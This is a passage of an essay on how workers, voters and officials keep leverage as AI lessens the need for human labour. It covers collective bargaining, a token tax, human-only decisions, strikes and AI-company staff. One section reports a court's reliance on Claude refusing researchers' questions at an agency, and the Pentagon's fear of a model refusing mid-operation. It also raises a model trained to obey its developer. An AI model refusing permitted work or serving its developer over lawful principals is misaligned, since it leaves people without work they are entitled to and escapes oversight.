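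American competition law may forbid the five papers to bargain together, since it restricts price agreements between rivals. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators for "safe harbor" rules that would permit it. They also want producers to publish in ways that stop developers from taking material without permission, but this protects only new work, because developers have already copied much of the old. Some developers, they note, train on the output of other companies' models, which lets them avoid bargaining with producers. The proposal increases developers' dependence on people, but only for as long as developers need new human work.

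### Taxing AI use

A tax could make AI a worse alternative to workers by raising its price. *Position* proposes a *token tax*, which would add a percentage to what developers charge for tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write).

Developers could under-report the tokens, so cloud companies would check the count. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate, and as a last resort they would inspect the model from the inside. Because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, *Position* suggests different rates. Each country would collect the tax where people use the tokens, so countries without data centres would get revenue too. The plan is weaker where one firm owns both the cloud and the model, because it would be checking itself. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no bill for the government to tax, which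 *Position* lists as an unsolved problem.

The tax would give workers more power only if employers paid it. In the example of the job worth 100 points, a 10 per cent tax paid by the employer would raise the cost of AI from 30 to 33 and the worker's share from 25 to 26.5. But *Position* proposes taxing only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, and exempting AI services that businesses buy from one another. An employer who buys AI to do a clerk's work would therefore probably pay nothing extra, and the clerk would gain no bargaining power.

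In this form, the token tax mainly raises money, which a government could spend on cash payments. It also gives the government a reason to want more AI use. *Position* itself compares states that rely on AI revenue to oil states, and a token tax would be part of that revenue.

### Jobs that only people may do

A law can also keep people necessary by forbidding machines from doing certain work. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons would have meant that the Pentagon still needed people to decide when to fire a wider range of weapons.

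Such a rule directly raises elites' dependence on people, but how much power it gives those people depends on whether they can refuse. Requiring one officer to approve every strike offers little protection if the president can replace that officer within an hour. Requiring the agreement of many officers whom the president could not dismiss at will would protect people better. It would also be slower, and generals who fear a faster enemy will object to the delay.

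### AI systems that refuse

Developers could instead train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully. These refusals would partly serve the same purpose as disobedience by soldiers and officials, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a government might respond. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

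The fear is reasonable, and it applies to any system that can refuse by mistake. A model that refused only to help with a coup would give a lawful government less reason to object than Anthropic's broader limits did. But a government that planned a coup could claim the same fear and buy a more obedient model. One developer's rule works only if the government has no other adequate supplier, so all the developers would have to adopt the rule, or a law would have to require it.

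Refusals also give power to whoever decides what the model refuses. A developer that can train a model to refuse illegal orders from a president could also train it to refuse legal ones, or to obey the developer, so outsiders would need a way to check the training.

### Acting while people are still needed

Workers can demand limits on AI most effectively before it can do their jobs. The table gives invented figures for workers who threaten to strike unless their employer promises not to replace them.

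| Share of the work AI can do | Weekly cost of a strike to the employer | Weekly savings he would give up by promising |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $0 |
| 40 per cent | $6 million | $2 million |
| 80 per cent | $2 million | $4 million |

If the employer compares only the two weekly amounts, he will give the promise in the first two rows and refuse in the last. A more patient employer would also consider that the promise lasts longer than a strike, and would refuse sooner. Few workers will strike over a threat they can't yet see, and by the time everybody sees it, the strike has lost most of its force.

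American film and television writers acted fairly early, when studios could not have made their programmes with AI alone. They struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. But the contract ran for only three years, so the writers would have to defend these limits in 2026, whatever AI could do by then.

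An employer's promise does little to protect workers once he stops needing them, because they can no longer punish him for breaking it. Workers who have leverage now would do better to use it to get things that someone else will enforce, such as legal rights, seats on boards or property. *Position* similarly argues that governments should pass taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Voters in a democracy have more time to use their leverage than strikers do, because AI can't cast their votes.

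The staff of AI companies are in a stronger position than most workers because few other people can do their jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they had a good alternative, while the board had no one to replace them. Nearly all of them signed, so the board could not divide them.

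They used this power to bring back their boss, and many of them also stood to gain financially from it. Employees would find it harder to make a company slow down or refuse to work for a government, because its managers can answer that a competitor would take the work. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow AI development only if the whole industry does. Employees who wanted more than that would have to organise across competing companies.

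Anthropic's researchers may not have long to use the threat of resigning as leverage. thezvi describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If the plan works, Anthropic will need its researchers less, and a threat to resign will put less pressure on it than the same threat put on OpenAI's board in 2023.
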